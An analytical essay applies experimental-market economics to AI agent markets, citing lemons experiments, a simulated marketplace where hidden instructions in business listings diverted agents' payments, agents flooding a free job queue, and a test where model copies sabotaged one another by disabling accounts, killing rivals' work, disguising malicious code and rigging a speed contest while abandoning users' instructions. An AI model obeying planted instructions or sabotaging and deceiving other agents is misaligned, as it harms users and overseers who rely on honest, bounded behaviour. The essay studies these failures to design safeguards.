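A trader can follow the no-loss rule and still lose money if the goods are not what the seller promised. Suppose a good unit is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 6 to make, while a poor one is worth 4 and costs 2. Buyers cannot tell them apart until they have paid. At a price of 7, a seller earns 1 on a good unit and 5 on a poor one. Buyers who have been cheated will refuse to pay more than 4, which is less than a good unit costs to make, so sellers will make only poor ones. The surplus from each trade falls from 4 to 2, even though no one who trades now loses money.

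Lynch, Miller and colleagues (1986), in *Product Quality, Consumer Information and "Lemons" in Experimental Markets*, studied markets in which sellers chose the quality of their goods and better quality cost more. In their report to the US Federal Trade Commission, *Experimental Studies of Markets with Buyers Ignorant of Quality Before Purchase* (1986), they conclude that sellers who could not develop reputations would offer only poor goods. Requiring truthful advertising or labelling was enough to make sellers build a reputation for quality, but the need to win repeat customers was not.

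*The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets* (2022) repeated the test with updated rules and found strong support for the original results. Sellers could make non-binding claims about quality, and they had fixed identities, so buyers could remember who had cheated them. Fixed identities by themselves did not lead to efficient outcomes. Researchers propose permanent identities as one of the main safeguards for markets of AI agents, but identities only make it possible to punish dishonest sellers and do not ensure that anyone will.

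Sellers can sometimes prove quality without a regulator. Miller and Plott's *Product Quality Signaling in Experimental Markets* reports on 11 markets in which some sellers had "super" goods that looked the same as "regular" ones. All sellers could pay for visible extras, and in most of the markets buyers could use these to identify the super goods. In a few markets, some or all of the sellers of both grades chose the same extras, so buyers could learn little from them. Signaling works only when the extras are not worth buying for a seller with regular goods. It can also be wasteful, since the seller may spend more on an extra than it is worth to the buyer.

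A rule against false labels is a better remedy if someone can enforce it. The rule-maker has to be able to check the quality of the goods, but doesn't need to know what buyers would pay or what the goods cost to make. In a double auction the check has to happen before anyone quotes, because the exchange treats all units as interchangeable and would otherwise rank a seller of poor goods first for asking the lowest price.

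### Agents that take the first offer

When goods differ, buyers' agents have to check sellers' claims and compare offers themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and others acted for the businesses. The customers' agents searched a directory, messaged businesses, received offers and paid. An order was worth nothing to the customer if any required item or amenity was missing.

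Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as awards they never won or thousands of imaginary satisfied customers. Others hid instructions there for customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected by these tricks, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of them. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The last two, both small open models, were also particularly susceptible to fake credentials and reviews.

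All the models were also biased towards the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to deceive, always took the first offer in some of the tests.

How much this harms customers is less clear. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether an agent's choice depended on the order of search results. If the three offers in this test were also equally good, taking the first one did no harm. But the agents could not have checked that without waiting for the other offers, and a business with a better meal could lose the sale because its agent replied a second later.

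Choosing from more businesses also led to worse results. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Several models came close to the best possible result when the directory listed only the three best matches, so much of the loss came from the search. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may search more carefully.

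The marketplace could reduce the advantage of replying first by holding all offers for a minute and then delivering them together in random order. This resembles a batch auction, and the operator would not need to know anything about the businesses. An agent might still choose whichever offer it read first, but a business could no longer get that position by replying faster.

False claims are harder to deal with, because the operator has to work out which claims are true. It could check an award against the official list of winners and accept reviews only from customers who had paid. A filter could remove some hidden instructions, although attackers would look for wording that it missed. The operator would also need a reason to do this work. A marketplace that takes a commission earns as much from a dishonest restaurant as from an honest one, at least until customers leave.

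### A queue with no price

The agents in these markets at least had to pay for what they took. In tests that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity, and submitting a request was free. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

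Each agent had a reason to send extra requests. Suppose ten agents want one place and the system picks a request at random. If each agent sends one request, each has a 10 per cent chance. An agent that sends 91 while the others send one each has a 91 per cent chance. If all ten send 91, each is back to a 10 per cent chance, and the system has 910 requests to process. Every extra request harms the other agents, much as each trade did in Plott's market.

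Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompting, motivations and willingness to collaborate. An auction would depend less on their goodwill. The operator could auction the available places, let each agent submit one bid per job, and charge every winner the highest losing bid. Sending the same bid thousands of times would achieve nothing. The operator would need to know only how many jobs the system could handle, since the bids would show which jobs mattered most.

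A fixed charge per request would be simpler, but the operator would have to guess the right amount. Too low a charge would let the flood of requests continue, and too high a charge would leave the system idle. Either method would favour agents with rich owners. A company running its own agents could avoid this by giving each team a budget of tokens to spend on places. In an open system, the operator would also have to stop owners from entering the same job under many names.

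### When taking is cheaper than buying

An auction for places works only if agents cannot get a place without bidding. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of the same model worked on the same machine, each with instructions to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. The instructions were incompatible, and at first none of the copies knew about the others.

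The agents soon decided that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to fight back. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to label its own version as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone.

Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. Greater capability could speed up the fighting as well as make a truce more likely.

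Suppose the three owners value the choice of language at 10, 8 and 5. An ordinary auction would give the choice to the first owner for about 8. But the third owner's agent has administrator rights and can easily lock out the other two, so it has no reason to bid. The first owner's agent would also be foolish to pay 8 for a choice that a rival could reverse a minute later. Unless something protects the winner, the result depends on who is best at sabotage rather than on the bids.

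Every double auction relies on rules that protect people's property from force and fraud, in addition to its rules for trading. These protections are easy to overlook in laboratory markets because the experimenter supplies them. Plott's instructions made every accepted bid a binding contract and forbade participants to say anything to one another except bids and acceptances. The experimenter also checked their accounts. Students could not take a seller's card or cross a rival's bid off the blackboard.

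Some of the Mythos 5 agents invented their own rule. They held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up control of the software. This was far better than sabotage, but it was not neutral. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem fair but that it was likely to win. The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions, even though the fastest program may not be the one the users need.

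Better permissions would prevent most of the sabotage. The operator could give each agent an account that could not delete other agents' work or change their access, and let only an approved process replace the live software. To prevent interference without stopping agents from doing their jobs, the operator would need to know what access each task required.

Permissions cannot settle which language the software should use, because the three users had given conflicting orders and the test included no rule for whose order should prevail. An auction could decide this only if someone with authority over the software had first agreed to sell the choice. If one of the users already had the right to choose, making that user bid for it would be a mistake, and the agents would need to ask a person in charge.
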